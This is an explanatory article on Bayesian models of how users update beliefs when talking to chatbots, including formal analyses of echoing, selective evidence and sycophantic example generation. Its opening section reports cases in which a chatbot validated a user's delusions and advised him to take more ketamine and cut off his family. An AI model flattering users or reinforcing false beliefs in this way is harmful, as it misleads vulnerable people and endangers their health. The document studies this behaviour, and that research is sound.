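# Bayesian models of belief updating in conversations between people and AI

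## How a rational listener updates on what someone says

Bayesian models of belief updating use probability to describe how confident a person should be in a claim and how much new evidence should change that confidence. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long used these models to study how people learn from each other, and since 2025 researchers have applied them to conversations between people and AI chatbots. A chatbot's answer often depends on what the user has just said, so a user who treats the answer as independent evidence can reach a wrong conclusion even if she reasons perfectly in every other way.

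Much of the interest comes from cases in which people developed seriously false beliefs while talking with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, started using ChatGPT in 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice, and in May 2025 he began discussing with it the theory that the world is a computer simulation. Kashmir Hill told his story in The New York Times, and The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) reprints its opening. Longreads (2025) quotes a passage that says he had no relevant history of mental illness, and in which ChatGPT tells him that the world was built to contain him and that he is "waking up". *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that within weeks Torres believed he was trapped in a false universe, and that on the chatbot's advice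 he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The paper calls such episodes, in which confidence in a false claim grows over a conversation, delusional spirals. It cites the Human Line Project, which has documented almost 300 cases.

People usually blame these delusions on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or validate the user beyond what the evidence warrants. Case reports can't settle whether they are right. The blogger John Gruber (2025) objected that Hill had plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, whose team examined 17 reported cases, spoke of "a sort of echo chamber for one" in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. In the same article, the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor thought that AI can spark the spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone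 prone to it. Formal models address the narrower question of whether agreement alone could lead a careful reasoner to false certainty. A detail that Gruber quotes from Hill's article suggests how it might. Torres thought of ChatGPT as a very powerful search engine and did not know that it tended to flatter its users, so whatever he inferred from its answers rested on a mistaken view of their source.

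### Odds, likelihood ratios and log-odds

A person's prior is the probability she gives a claim before she takes in a piece of evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 50% becomes 1 to 1 and 80% becomes 4 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

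The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive medical test, it is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003). A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

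Suppose a user holds a claim at 50% and asks a partner who endorses true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.2. If the partner endorses the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so her odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1 and her posterior is 80%. She then asks a second, equally reliable partner who has not yet spoken to her or the first partner. If he also endorses the claim, her odds rise to 16:1, or about 94%.

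Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + logarithm of the likelihood ratio

In base-2 log-odds, a 50% belief is 0, and each partner's endorsement adds 2, for a total of 4. A denial from either partner would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, and would have subtracted 2. The two endorsements were equally strong evidence, even though the first raised the user's belief by 30 percentage points and the second by only 14.

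### The evidence is that the partner said it

In that example, the user learned that two partners endorsed the claim, but not that it was true, and she never saw their reasons. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay collected on Read the Sequences, made this point with a speaker who reports the result of a coin toss: "The spoken sentence is not the fact itself". The listener should ask in which possible worlds this kind of speaker would have said this sentence, so she needs a model of what leads her partner to say something.

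Knowing that a partner is right 80% of the time is not enough to determine how far to update, because the more readily someone agrees, the weaker the evidence from his agreement and the stronger the evidence from his dissent. Suppose a more agreeable partner endorses every true claim and 40% of false ones. If half of all claims are true, he is also right 80% of the time, but his endorsement has a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, which takes the user from 50% to about 71%. His denial would show that the claim is false, since he never denies a true one.

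The Monty Hall puzzle is the classic demonstration that the meaning of an observation depends on how it came about. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, Monty, opens door 3, and the car is not there. If Monty always opens a door that the contestant didn't pick and that doesn't hide the car, choosing at random when there are two such doors, then he opens door 3 with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and with probability 1 if it is behind door 2. The likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of door 2, which now has a probability of 2/3. If Monty had instead chosen between doors 2 and 3 at random and happened to miss the car, the ratio would have been 1, and doors 1 and 2 would have been equally likely.

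*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) attributes the usual mistake in the Monty Hall problem to updating in a "naive space", which contains the possible locations of the car but nothing about Monty. The remedy is a larger space that includes his protocol, meaning what he would have said or done in every circumstance. Updating in the naive space works when the speaker would have been equally likely to give this message in every situation compatible with it. A longer version of the paper adds a warning, which seems to fit chatbots well, that it can be far from clear what a speaker could have said and when, and that people may realize only after the fact that they needed to work it out.

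Things get worse when the partner reports evidence that the user can't inspect, such as a study or a news item. The listener then has only the message to work with, as *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) stresses for experts who testify in court. The forensic reasoning in *A defense of Columbo* (2010) gives a way to calculate what such a message is worth. Let p be the probability that the evidence exists if the claim is true, and q the probability that it exists if the claim is false. Let λ, a kind of "lie factor", be the probability that the witness reports the evidence when it does not exist, divided by the probability that he reports it when it does. If the report depends on the claim only through the evidence, its likelihood ratio is

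[p + λ(1 − p)] / [q + λ(1 − q)]

The report is as informative as the evidence when λ = 0 and carries no information when λ = 1. Even a small λ can greatly weaken strong evidence. For example, a hypothetical study with p = 0.9 and q = 0.01 multiplies the odds by 90 when seen first-hand, but by only a little over 8 when reported by a partner with a lie factor of 0.1. For λ between 0 and 1, a report can never multiply the odds by more than 1/λ, which is 10 for this partner. Once the evidence is strong enough to bring the report near that limit, only a more reliable partner would make the report much more informative.

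Bayes' rule in its simple form applies when the learner becomes certain of the evidence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real evidence is often too vague for that. This condition is easier to meet in a text conversation with an AI, because the user can be certain of the words on her screen even if she doubts everything they report.

### When two endorsements count as two

The step from 80% to 94% relied on the second partner's having made up his own mind. The exact condition is conditional independence: once the truth of the claim is fixed, one report tells you nothing about the other. In symbols, with E₁ and E₂ for the endorsements and H for the claim,

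P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and the same again with "not H" in place of H. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, independent sources are ones that each tune in to the item they report on, unaffected by what the others report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* relies on the same condition when it multiplies the likelihoods of separate experiments.

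Conditional independence allows good partners to agree more often than chance, because both track the truth. In the example, the user should at first give the second partner a 50% chance of endorsing the claim, then raise it to 68% after hearing the first partner endorse it. Agreement alone is therefore not evidence of collusion. The condition fails when the partners agree more often than tracking the truth would explain.

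In general, the likelihood ratio of the second endorsement is

P(E₂ | H and E₁) / P(E₂ | not H and E₁)

If the partners are conditionally independent, E₁ drops out and the ratio is 4, as before. If the second partner simply repeats the first, he is certain to endorse the claim whether it is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If he copies half the time and judges for himself otherwise, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

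| How the second partner answers | Likelihood ratio of his endorsement | Log-odds after both (base 2) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges for himself | 4 | 4 | 94% |
| Copies half the time | 1.5 | 2.6 | 86% |
| Always copies | 1 | 2 | 80% |

The user hears the same two endorsements in all three rows. If she adds 2 for each endorsement in every row, she will be overconfident in the second row and more so in the third, and she won't be able to detect this from the words alone.

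### What a Bayesian can expect of her own beliefs

Before she asks anybody, the user can work out where each answer would take her. With the first partner, she gives an endorsement and a denial equal chances. One would leave her at 80% and the other at 20%, and the average is 50%, exactly where she started. This is no accident of the numbers. For any claim H and any possible piece of evidence E,

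P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

A rational listener's expected posterior equals her prior. Dorst illustrates this in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* with a coin that is either fair or biased 70% towards heads. If she gives each possibility a probability of 50%, she expects heads with probability 60%. Heads would lower her belief that the coin is fair to 41.7%, and tails would raise it to 62.5%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 50%. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale. A Bayesian may expect her opinion to change, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average, because if she did, she should already have changed it.

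The guarantee depends on her own probabilities for what the partner will say, which come from her model of him. Suppose he endorses whatever she asks about, but she still believes he is right 80% of the time and treats each reply as an independent judgement. Anyone who knows how he works can predict that her belief will keep rising. Each endorsement multiplies her odds by 4, so ten endorsements take her from 50% to odds of about a million to one, whether or not the claim is true. With the correct model, each endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and she would stay at 50%.

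She has applied Bayes' rule correctly ten times, but her assumptions leave out how the evidence actually arises. Statisticians call this a misspecified model. She has had little warning of the problem, because on her assumptions a run of ten endorsements has a probability of about 5%, which is unusual but not alarming. A longer run would be less probable, but she can learn from that only if she has given some probability to the idea that her partner agrees with everything.

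### Why researchers model an ideal user

Researchers can model chatbot users as Bayesian reasoners without thinking that users multiply likelihood ratios in their heads. This approach is a form of rational analysis, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as treating human cognition as optimized to solve problems under certain constraints. The psychologist John R. Anderson introduced the term in 1990. The researcher specifies the mind's goals, models its environment, assumes as little as possible about its computational limits and derives the best possible behaviour. She then compares this with what people do, and revises the model if they differ.

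If a simulated user who never reasons lazily or wishfully still becomes certain of a falsehood after talking to a flattering chatbot, then laziness and wishful thinking are not needed to explain the error. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that their account requires no confirmation bias, only a user who is wrong about how the AI picks its examples. Chandra and colleagues draw the same conclusion from simulating a user who talks to a chatbot that sometimes picks its replies to please her.

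However, this inference shows that a good reasoner could go astray, but doesn't show whether Torres or anyone else reasoned well. Chandra and colleagues also treat the ideal user as an upper bound on how robust people can be, which looks too strong for users with a misspecified model. Someone who distrusts all chatbots for no good reason would ignore flattery that misleads the ideal user. An older complaint against rational analysis is that theorists invent environments to fit their data, producing "just-so stories". This complaint applies more to models of prehistoric life than to models of chatbots, whose behaviour researchers can measure.

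The approach has a precedent in work on polarisation, where two people see the same data and each becomes more confident in their initial view. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that this can be rational, though psychologists had often assumed otherwise. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so the same board favours Smith for Alice and Jones for Bob, with likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1. Two users who read the same chatbot reply could diverge in the same way if one takes it for an impartial judgement and the other for flattery. Jern and colleagues claim only that such explanations of the classic polarisation experiments are plausible, not that the participants actually reasoned this way.

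Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) argues that models of this kind miss the hardest part of the problem, which is that people can often foresee their own drift. Someone who moves to a liberal city can expect to become more liberal, but under the martingale property a standard Bayesian can't expect this. Dorst explains such drift with ambiguous evidence, which is evidence that people can rationally be unsure how to respond to. The user whose partner endorses everything can be modeled without ambiguous evidence, because she doesn't know how the partner works and so can't foresee her drift, even though someone who did know could predict it.

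## Four ways a partner's answers can depend on yours

A partner who endorses everything is the extreme case. More often, an answer depends partly on the truth and partly on something the user has already read, said or hoped for, and she has to work out how much of it is news. The correction for copying between two partners extends to any number of reports. Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the general rule, which is to ask how probable each report was given both the truth of the claim and all the reports before it. In a conversation with an AI, what came before also includes the user's own messages and whatever she has read on the subject. If we call all of that the history, the likelihood ratio of a reply is

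P(reply | H and history) / P(reply | not H and history)

Mulligan admits that this can be a lot of work, because the listener needs a view of how each source works, including its biases. Users usually simplify the task by leaving out the history. How much harm this does depends on how the reply became connected to that history.

### What causes what

Suppose a user suspects that a new medicine is giving her headaches, and an AI tells her something that supports the idea. Her suspicion and the AI's answer may both come from the same article blaming the medicine, without either causing the other. If the AI simply reports what the article says, it would have given this answer whether or not the medicine is to blame, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Mulligan's example is a pair of weather forecasters who work from the same radar data. If neither can misread the data, the second forecast adds nothing,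 even if the second forecaster is the better one. If they can make mistakes, or if forecasting takes judgement, the second forecast is a check on the first, so agreement is some evidence that the first is right. The same applies to a radiologist and an AI that examine the same scan.

In an echo, the user tells the AI what she has noticed, and the AI repeats her claim in different words. Her message causes the reply. Given that message, the truth about the medicine makes no further difference to what the AI will say, so the ratio is again 1.

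Evidence generated from the user's stated guess can be new to her, which makes it harder to discount. She asks whether the medicine causes headaches, and the AI starts from her guess and supplies five cases that fit. Her guess led the AI to look for such cases, and it could have found five whether or not the medicine is causing her headaches, whereas five headaches among five randomly chosen patients would be strong evidence. The correct likelihood is the probability of these cases given both her guess and the truth. If the guess alone determines what the AI looks for, and there are always enough cases to find, the likelihood ratio is 1 even though every case is real. Batista and Griffiths base their account of sycophancy on this mechanism.

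An AI can also select evidence to please the user. Suppose it has read several studies and tells her about one she would like. Its report depends on the truth, which influences what the studies found, and on her opinion, which influences the AI's choice among them. Suppose each study independently supports her claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A supportive study picked at random would have a likelihood ratio of 4. If the AI has read three studies and reports a supportive one whenever it can, she hears of one with probability 0.992 if the claim is true and 0.488 if it is false, so the ratio is only about 2. The ratio falls further as the AI reads more studies, reaching 1.12 with ten. A report of a study against her claim is very strong evidence, because the AI gives one only if it has found no study in her favour. With three studies, such a report divides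 her odds by 64.

A single reply can combine several of these, for example by repeating the user's claim and then adding a study chosen to suit it.

### Double counting an echo

Suppose the user's headaches stopped during a week when she forgot her tablets. She thinks this was three times as likely if the medicine is causing the headaches as if it isn't. If she started at 50%, her odds rise to 3:1, or 75%. She tells the AI, and it replies that the timing points to the medicine. If she treats this reply as new evidence, as strong as the first, she multiplies by 3 again and reaches 9:1, or 90%. Another round would bring her to 27:1, or 96%. The correct odds are still 3:1, because the AI had only her report to go on and would have said the same if the medicine were harmless and the headaches had stopped by chance. She is double counting, which means treating the same evidence as new when someone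 else repeats it.

She might still learn from the reply how strong her evidence was. If the AI explains that headaches like hers often come and go from week to week, she might decide that the good week was worth only 2 to 1. In that case she should replace the 3 with a 2 rather than multiply the two numbers, so her odds become 2 to 1.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trace every report back to the distinct observations it draws on, which they call evidence roots. With the prior and the reliability of the sources held fixed, the Bayesian answer depends only on the set of roots, however many reports repeat them. A reader should therefore be equally confident after one sentence and after eight rounds of quotation and summary, if both go back to the same observation. A new observation should then change her confidence by the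 same amount in either case. Huang and colleagues supply the full ancestry of every report and train language models to follow it, whereas a chatbot user usually has to guess where a report came from.

Their formula also covers a case between an echo and a second opinion, where one source of uncertain reliability reports two separate observations. Suppose the source has been right seven times and wrong once, and the listener had no view of its reliability before that. The formula then implies that the first report multiplies her odds by 4 and a second, agreeing report multiplies them by only 3, for a total of 12 instead of 16. The second report adds less because, if the source is less reliable than its record suggests, both reports are less reliable. Asking the same AI again in a fresh chat should probably count for even less, because the formula assumes that a source's errors are independent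 once its reliability is fixed, whereas an AI that has a fact wrong will often get it wrong in both chats.

### A partner who is known to be a yes-man

The simplest partner who wants to please says only whether he agrees, without offering evidence. Suppose he agrees automatically 60% of the time, and otherwise gives an honest judgement that is right 80% of the time. The user knows these rates but can't tell which he is doing each time. If her claim is true, he agrees with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. If it is false, he agrees with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. His agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.92 / 0.68, or about 1.35, so it raises her confidence in the claim from 50% to about 58%.

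He disagrees only when he is being honest, so flattering you 60% of the time doesn't weaken his disagreement as evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.08 / 0.32, or one quarter, the same as for a partner who never flatters. One disagreement offsets between four and five of his agreements.

If he agrees ten times in a row, a naive user who thinks he is always honest again passes a million to one, whereas a user who knows about his habit multiplies her odds by 1.35 each time and reaches about 21:1. Both calculations assume that the rounds are independent given the truth, so that each time he decides afresh whether to flatter her and also judges the claim afresh. This is doubtful, because someone who considers the same claim ten times will mostly repeat his own mistakes. Suppose instead that he makes up his mind once, and that only the flattery varies from round to round. The likelihood ratio of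 ten agreements is then

(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6¹⁰) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 3.9

By the tenth agreement she can be nearly sure that he honestly agrees with her, but his agreement is still only one judgement by someone who is right 80% of the time, so further agreements cannot take her past odds of 4:1.

| How the user reads ten agreements, starting from 50% | Odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest, judges afresh each time | 1,048,576:1 | 99.9999% |
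| Flatters 60% of the time, judges afresh each time | 21:1 | 95% |
| Flatters 60% of the time, makes up his mind once | 3.9:1 | 80% |
| Always flatters | 1:1 | 50% |

The naive user can become confident in a false claim even when her partner sometimes disagrees. If he judges the false claim afresh each time, he will agree about seven times in ten. For her, the three disagreements cancel three of the agreements, and the remaining four, at 4:1 each, bring her to 256:1 in favour of the claim. From the same ten replies, a user who knows about his habit of agreeing should give the claim only about an 11% chance of being true.

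### Dependence, unreliability and bias

A partner who answers by tossing a coin is completely independent of the user but unreliable, so his agreement or disagreement provides no evidence. The yes-man can look much more reliable. If the user's answers and the yes-man's honest judgements are each right 80% of the time, his automatic agreement is right 80% of the time too. His record then shows the same accuracy as an honest expert's, and only a comparison with the user's own answers would expose him.

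The two defects can also occur together. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who rolls a die before answering an exam question. He copies his neighbour Beth unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite of her answer. If Beth is right five times in six, Chad is right about 72% of the time. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty from hers, but someone who has already seen hers learns from his only whether he rolled a six. Someone who saw Chad's answer first would still learn more about the correct answer from Beth's.

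A biased partner leans towards one answer no matter what the user thinks. One way to tell bias from dependence on the user is to put the opposite view to him. A partner who is biased against the medicine will blame it in both conversations, whereas a yes-man will tend to blame it in one and clear it in the other. If the listener knows about a bias, she can allow for it by comparing what her partner said with what she expected him to say. Mulligan recommends a formula of this kind by the statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish:

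new confidence = old confidence + λ × (reported confidence − expected report)

The weight λ increases with the partner's independent insight. Mulligan is 80% confident that a tax rise on the rich is just, and expects a conservative colleague to be about 20% confident. Mulligan learns almost nothing if the colleague gives that answer, but learns a lot if the colleague thinks the tax is just.

Mulligan also applies the formula to three equally successful gamblers who each give a horse an 80% chance of winning. The first two judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a statistical system. The first gambler expected to hear 80% from the second, so she stays at 80%. She expected about 40% from the third, gives him a λ of 0.3, and rises to 92%. Mulligan picked these weights by hand, and the formula doesn't determine what λ a chatbot user should give her AI. But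 if she expects the AI to repeat her own confidence back to her, and it does, the difference between what she heard and what she expected is zero, and she should stay where she is.

Dependence can even make agreement stronger evidence. A partner who automatically disagrees 60% of the time, and is otherwise like the yes-man, agrees only when he is answering honestly, so his agreement is worth the full 4 to 1. In Barnett's most extreme case, Beth and Chad are each right five times in six and contradict each other whenever they can. They never make the same mistake, so when they agree, they must be right.

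### Whether dependent agreement adds support

Philosophers who study disagreement are divided over whether a dependent opinion should count at all. Barnett quotes Adam Elga, who calls it "completely uncontroversial" that a further opinion should move a person only as far as she considers it independent of those she has already heard. Thomas Kelly, who opposes Elga in the wider debate, also holds that the number of people who share an opinion means little unless their opinions are independent.

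Jennifer Lackey challenged this view in 2013. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer. If he first checked her working, or at least considered whether she is any good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that her answer is right. If he copied blindly, he would have copied anyone, so he isn't her equal as a reasoner and his opinion deserved no weight to begin with. Lackey argues that neither case requires a principle about dependence to explain how much weight his agreement deserves.

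Barnett replies with an example. Millions of people can tell a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that they never misapply. Dawn uses an equally reliable method based on head movements. She judges a passing chicken to be female, and everyone else judges it to be male. An onlooker who knows all this should be 50% confident that it is female, because the disagreement is between two methods. The millions are as rational and accurate as Dawn, and each may have discovered the method alone, so neither irrationality nor copying can explain why their greater number adds no weight. Barnett's explanation is that their agreement was predictable. On this account, a second person's belief is completely dependent on the first's if the listener could have been certain in advance that the second would hold it, given that the first did.

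Barnett can accept much of what Lackey says about checking. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad finds and corrects half of her mistakes. Her answer alone justifies odds of 5:1 that it is right, or 83%. Chad always agrees with her when she is right and half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds to 10:1, or 91%. If he had worked independently and been as good as she is, his agreement would have raised the probability to 96%.

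In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) had argued that a similar principle in Alvin Goldman's work is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. He offers a qualified defence of novices who side with the majority of experts. Much of this dispute seems to be about what "dependent" means. If it means that one opinion caused the other, Chad's checking is a counterexample. But if it means that, given what the listener already knows, the agreement was equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the principle follows from Bayes' rule.

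The causal meaning of dependence is a poor guide to how much support a chatbot's answer gives a claim. An AI that looks up a claim only because the user made it still gives her real support if it would have told her had the claim been wrong. Two AIs that have never communicated may give answers as redundant as the chicken-sexers' if they learned from the same text.

### Correlation neglect

Economists have studied what happens when people don't make these corrections. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, model people who don't allow for repetition in what they hear. In such a group, a person's influence depends on her connections as well as her accuracy, because her opinion reaches the others by several routes and they count it each time. Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, tested this idea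 in an experiment and found that people gained influence by listening to many others as well as by being widely heard.

The clearest evidence that people double count comes from Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. They paid participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate accurately the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each generated an independent and equally good estimate. One group saw all four estimates, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0. A second group saw A's 12 and the averages of A's estimate with each of the other three, which were 10.5, 11 and 6. The second group could recover the original estimates with simple arithmetic, so both groups had the same information and should have answered 7.75, the mean of the four original estimates. Anyone who averaged the second set of numbers would give A's estimate 62.5% of the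 weight instead of 25%, and would answer 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks.

Enke and Zimmermann measured neglect on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The median was 0.68 for participants who received correlated messages and 0.05 for those who didn't. Most participants scored near 0 or 1. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the neglect.

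The neglectful answers swung too far towards whatever A had reported. They were not biased on average, because A's estimate was as likely to be too high as too low. In the example the true number was 10, so neglect happened to bring people closer to it. Accidents like this make the mistake hard to learn from. When an AI echoes a user, she is in the position of computer A, and she always swings too far towards what she already thought. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a whole population in which users treat an AI as independent although it has learned from them.

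Difficulty with arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main cause. The neglect disappeared with only two computers and one averaged message, but returned when Enke and Zimmermann gave participants more messages based on the same two estimates, although the calculation was no harder. Participants who switched between correlated and uncorrelated tasks, and so had to notice the difference, did much better than those who saw only correlated ones. It is unclear how far this carries over to chatbots. A user who talks to a single AI has fewer sources to track, but the participants in Bonn had a diagram of where every number came from and had to pass a test on it before starting.

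## Evidence generated from the user's own guess

The participants in Bonn gave one number too much weight because it reached them by several routes. A chatbot user can make a similar mistake when the AI generates new examples from her own guess, even if she never hears the same thing twice. Batista and Griffiths work out what happens to her beliefs during such a conversation.

### Why the average belief stays put

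The user in the model has some initial evidence and several hypotheses that could explain it, each with a probability, and she names one as her guess. Batista and Griffiths assume that she names each hypothesis with a probability equal to her belief in it, so a user who is 90% sure of a hypothesis names it 90% of the time. An impartial AI would ignore her guess and take its next example from the world. The sycophantic AI produces an example that would be typical if her guess were true. The user is naive, so she assumes the example came from an impartial AI and updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule.

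Suppose the user is 90% sure that a new medicine is giving her headaches and 10% sure that the cause is lack of sleep, which it is. She asks the AI about people like her, and it describes one case at a time, in which a headache followed either a tablet or a short night. If the medicine is the cause, 80% of headaches follow a tablet, and if lack of sleep is the cause, 80% follow a short night. If the first case is a short night, it multiplies her odds on sleep by 4 and raises her belief in it from 10% to 30.8%. If the first case is a tablet, it divides her odds on sleep by 4 and lowers her belief in it from 10% to 2.7%.

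An impartial AI would give her a short-night case 80% of the time, because sleep really is the cause. After one case, her belief in the truth would rise to 25% on average. If eight of the first ten cases followed a short night, her odds on sleep would go from 1:9 to about 455:1. Batista and Griffiths show that, in general, the log-likelihoods of impartial examples add up, so the hypothesis that makes the real examples least surprising on average becomes more probable than all the others. If the truth is among her hypotheses, her confidence in it approaches 100% as she sees more examples.

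With the sycophantic AI the sum comes out differently. Write P(h) for her current belief in a hypothesis h, and d for an example. When she receives d, she moves to

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σₖ P(d | k) P(k)

where the sum runs over all her hypotheses k. To find her average new belief, weight each result by the chance that the AI supplies that example. The AI hears the guess k with probability P(k), and then produces d from it with probability P(d | k), so the chance is

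Σₖ P(d | k) P(k)

This sum is also the denominator, so the two cancel and leave P(d | h) P(h). Adding this up over every possible example gives P(h), because the probabilities of the examples under h total 1. On average, she ends up believing h as much as before.

In the headache example, the AI supplies a short-night case with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The user's average belief in the sleep explanation afterwards is 0.26 × 30.8% + 0.74 × 2.7%, or 10%, which equals her starting belief. Any Bayesian's belief is a martingale under her own probabilities, meaning that she expects its future average to equal its current value. Here it is also a martingale under the actual probabilities, because the AI produces examples with exactly the probabilities she expects.

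The cancellation depends on the user naming guesses in proportion to her confidence, but people asked for a hypothesis may well give their favourite every time. She would then always name the medicine at first, and one case would lower her average belief in sleep from 10% to about 8%. The table compares the three situations, including where she ends up if the conversation continues indefinitely and she keeps updating her guess.

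| Where the AI's cases come from | Average belief in the truth after one case (from 10%) | Chance of ending up certain of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The real cause | 25% | 100% |
| A guess she names as often as she believes it | 10% | 10% |
| Whichever guess she currently favours | 8% | 5% |

Naming a favourite can help. If she had started out 90% sure of the truth, the same habit would have raised her chance of ending up certain of it from 90% to 95%. The AI strengthens her belief in whatever she favours, which helps her only if she already favours the truth.

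### Where each user ends up

Individual users' beliefs can change even when the average does not. Batista and Griffiths point out that a user who keeps receiving examples drawn from one guess will grow increasingly confident of that guess. They conclude that she is likely to become confident of something false, and their assumptions determine how likely this is.

The user's belief in any hypothesis is a martingale that stays between 0% and 100%, so it must converge. As long as the hypotheses predict different examples, it can only converge to 0% or 100%, because at any value in between the next example would move it again. The average belief across users never changes, so a hypothesis that starts at 10% must end at 100% for 10% of users and at 0% for the rest. If that hypothesis is true, nine in ten users end up certain of a false one. When there are several false hypotheses, these users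 divide among them in proportion to the starting probabilities.

The distribution of results is the same whether the user picks a guess once and sticks to it or picks a new one each round from her updated beliefs. If she sticks to her first guess, she becomes certain of it. If she keeps picking, the result follows from a theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) explains that drawing a hypothesis directly from the prior gives the same distribution as drawing an endless series of observations, each from the current predictions, and seeing which hypothesis the series singles out. The paper illustrates this with simulations that all begin from the same ten observations and then draw a thousand more from the model's own predictions. Each run settles on its own value, and the spread of the final values matches the uncertainty after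 the first ten observations.

So the AI adds no knowledge. It moves an uncertain user towards certainty in one hypothesis, and her chance of ending up with any given hypothesis equals her prior for it. This can happen quickly. If she names the medicine and sticks to it, and eight of the AI's ten cases follow a tablet, her odds on the medicine go from 9:1 to about 37,000:1. A survey that measured only the average belief of many such users would show no effect, even though almost all of them had become certain of some hypothesis.

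However, if two hypotheses predict the same examples, this kind of conversation can't help her tell them apart, so their relative probabilities stay where she started.

### Why the examples don't give the AI away

The user whose partner endorsed everything had at least a slight warning, since she gave a run of ten endorsements a probability of only about 5%. Here the user has no warning, because the tablet cases and short-night cases arrive in the mixture she expects, and the mixture changes to match her expectations as she grows surer that the medicine is to blame. Someone who read only the cases, without her messages, could not distinguish this AI from an honest one in a world where the medicine was to blame.

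She can test whether the AI's cases depend on what she typed by stating a guess she doesn't hold. Suppose that after those ten cases she tells the AI, preferably in a new chat, that she suspects lack of sleep. An AI that reports real cases would give about the same mix as before. If eight of the next ten cases follow a short night, neither cause explains both batches, but both are easily explained if the AI follows her guesses. If she assumes the medicine is to blame, the second batch is 4,096 times as probable from an AI that follows her guesses as from one that doesn't.

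But she has to consider that possibility first. A naive user would treat the second batch as ten more impartial cases, this time favouring sleep, and her odds on the medicine would fall from 37,000:1 back to the original 9:1. At the start of their paper, Batista and Griffiths suggest a quicker version of the same check, which is to ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer and then whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot will probably agree both times.

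### The 2-4-6 task

To see whether people behave like the user in the model, Batista and Griffiths adapted a classic experiment on how people test their ideas. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. The rule was that the numbers increased. Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule. Most of the others first announced a narrower rule, such as numbers going up in twos, after trying fewer than four sets on average. The six had tried eight on average, and more often tried sets that broke the pattern they had in mind.

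Psychologists often describe this as confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, instead called it a positive test strategy, in which people examine cases where they expect the rule to hold. Whether this is a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer who believes that television commercials sell his products, when any visual advertising would. More television commercials will never show him that his rule is too narrow, because they will all work. But if only prime-time commercials work, his rule is too broad, and he can only find out by running more commercials. Klayman and Ha calculate that when the phenomenon being explained is fairly rare, and the guess covers about the right number of cases, positive tests are more likely than negative ones to reveal an error.

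Wason chose a rule that makes positive tests useless. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports that usually about 20% of people succeed on their first attempt, close to the rate in 1960.

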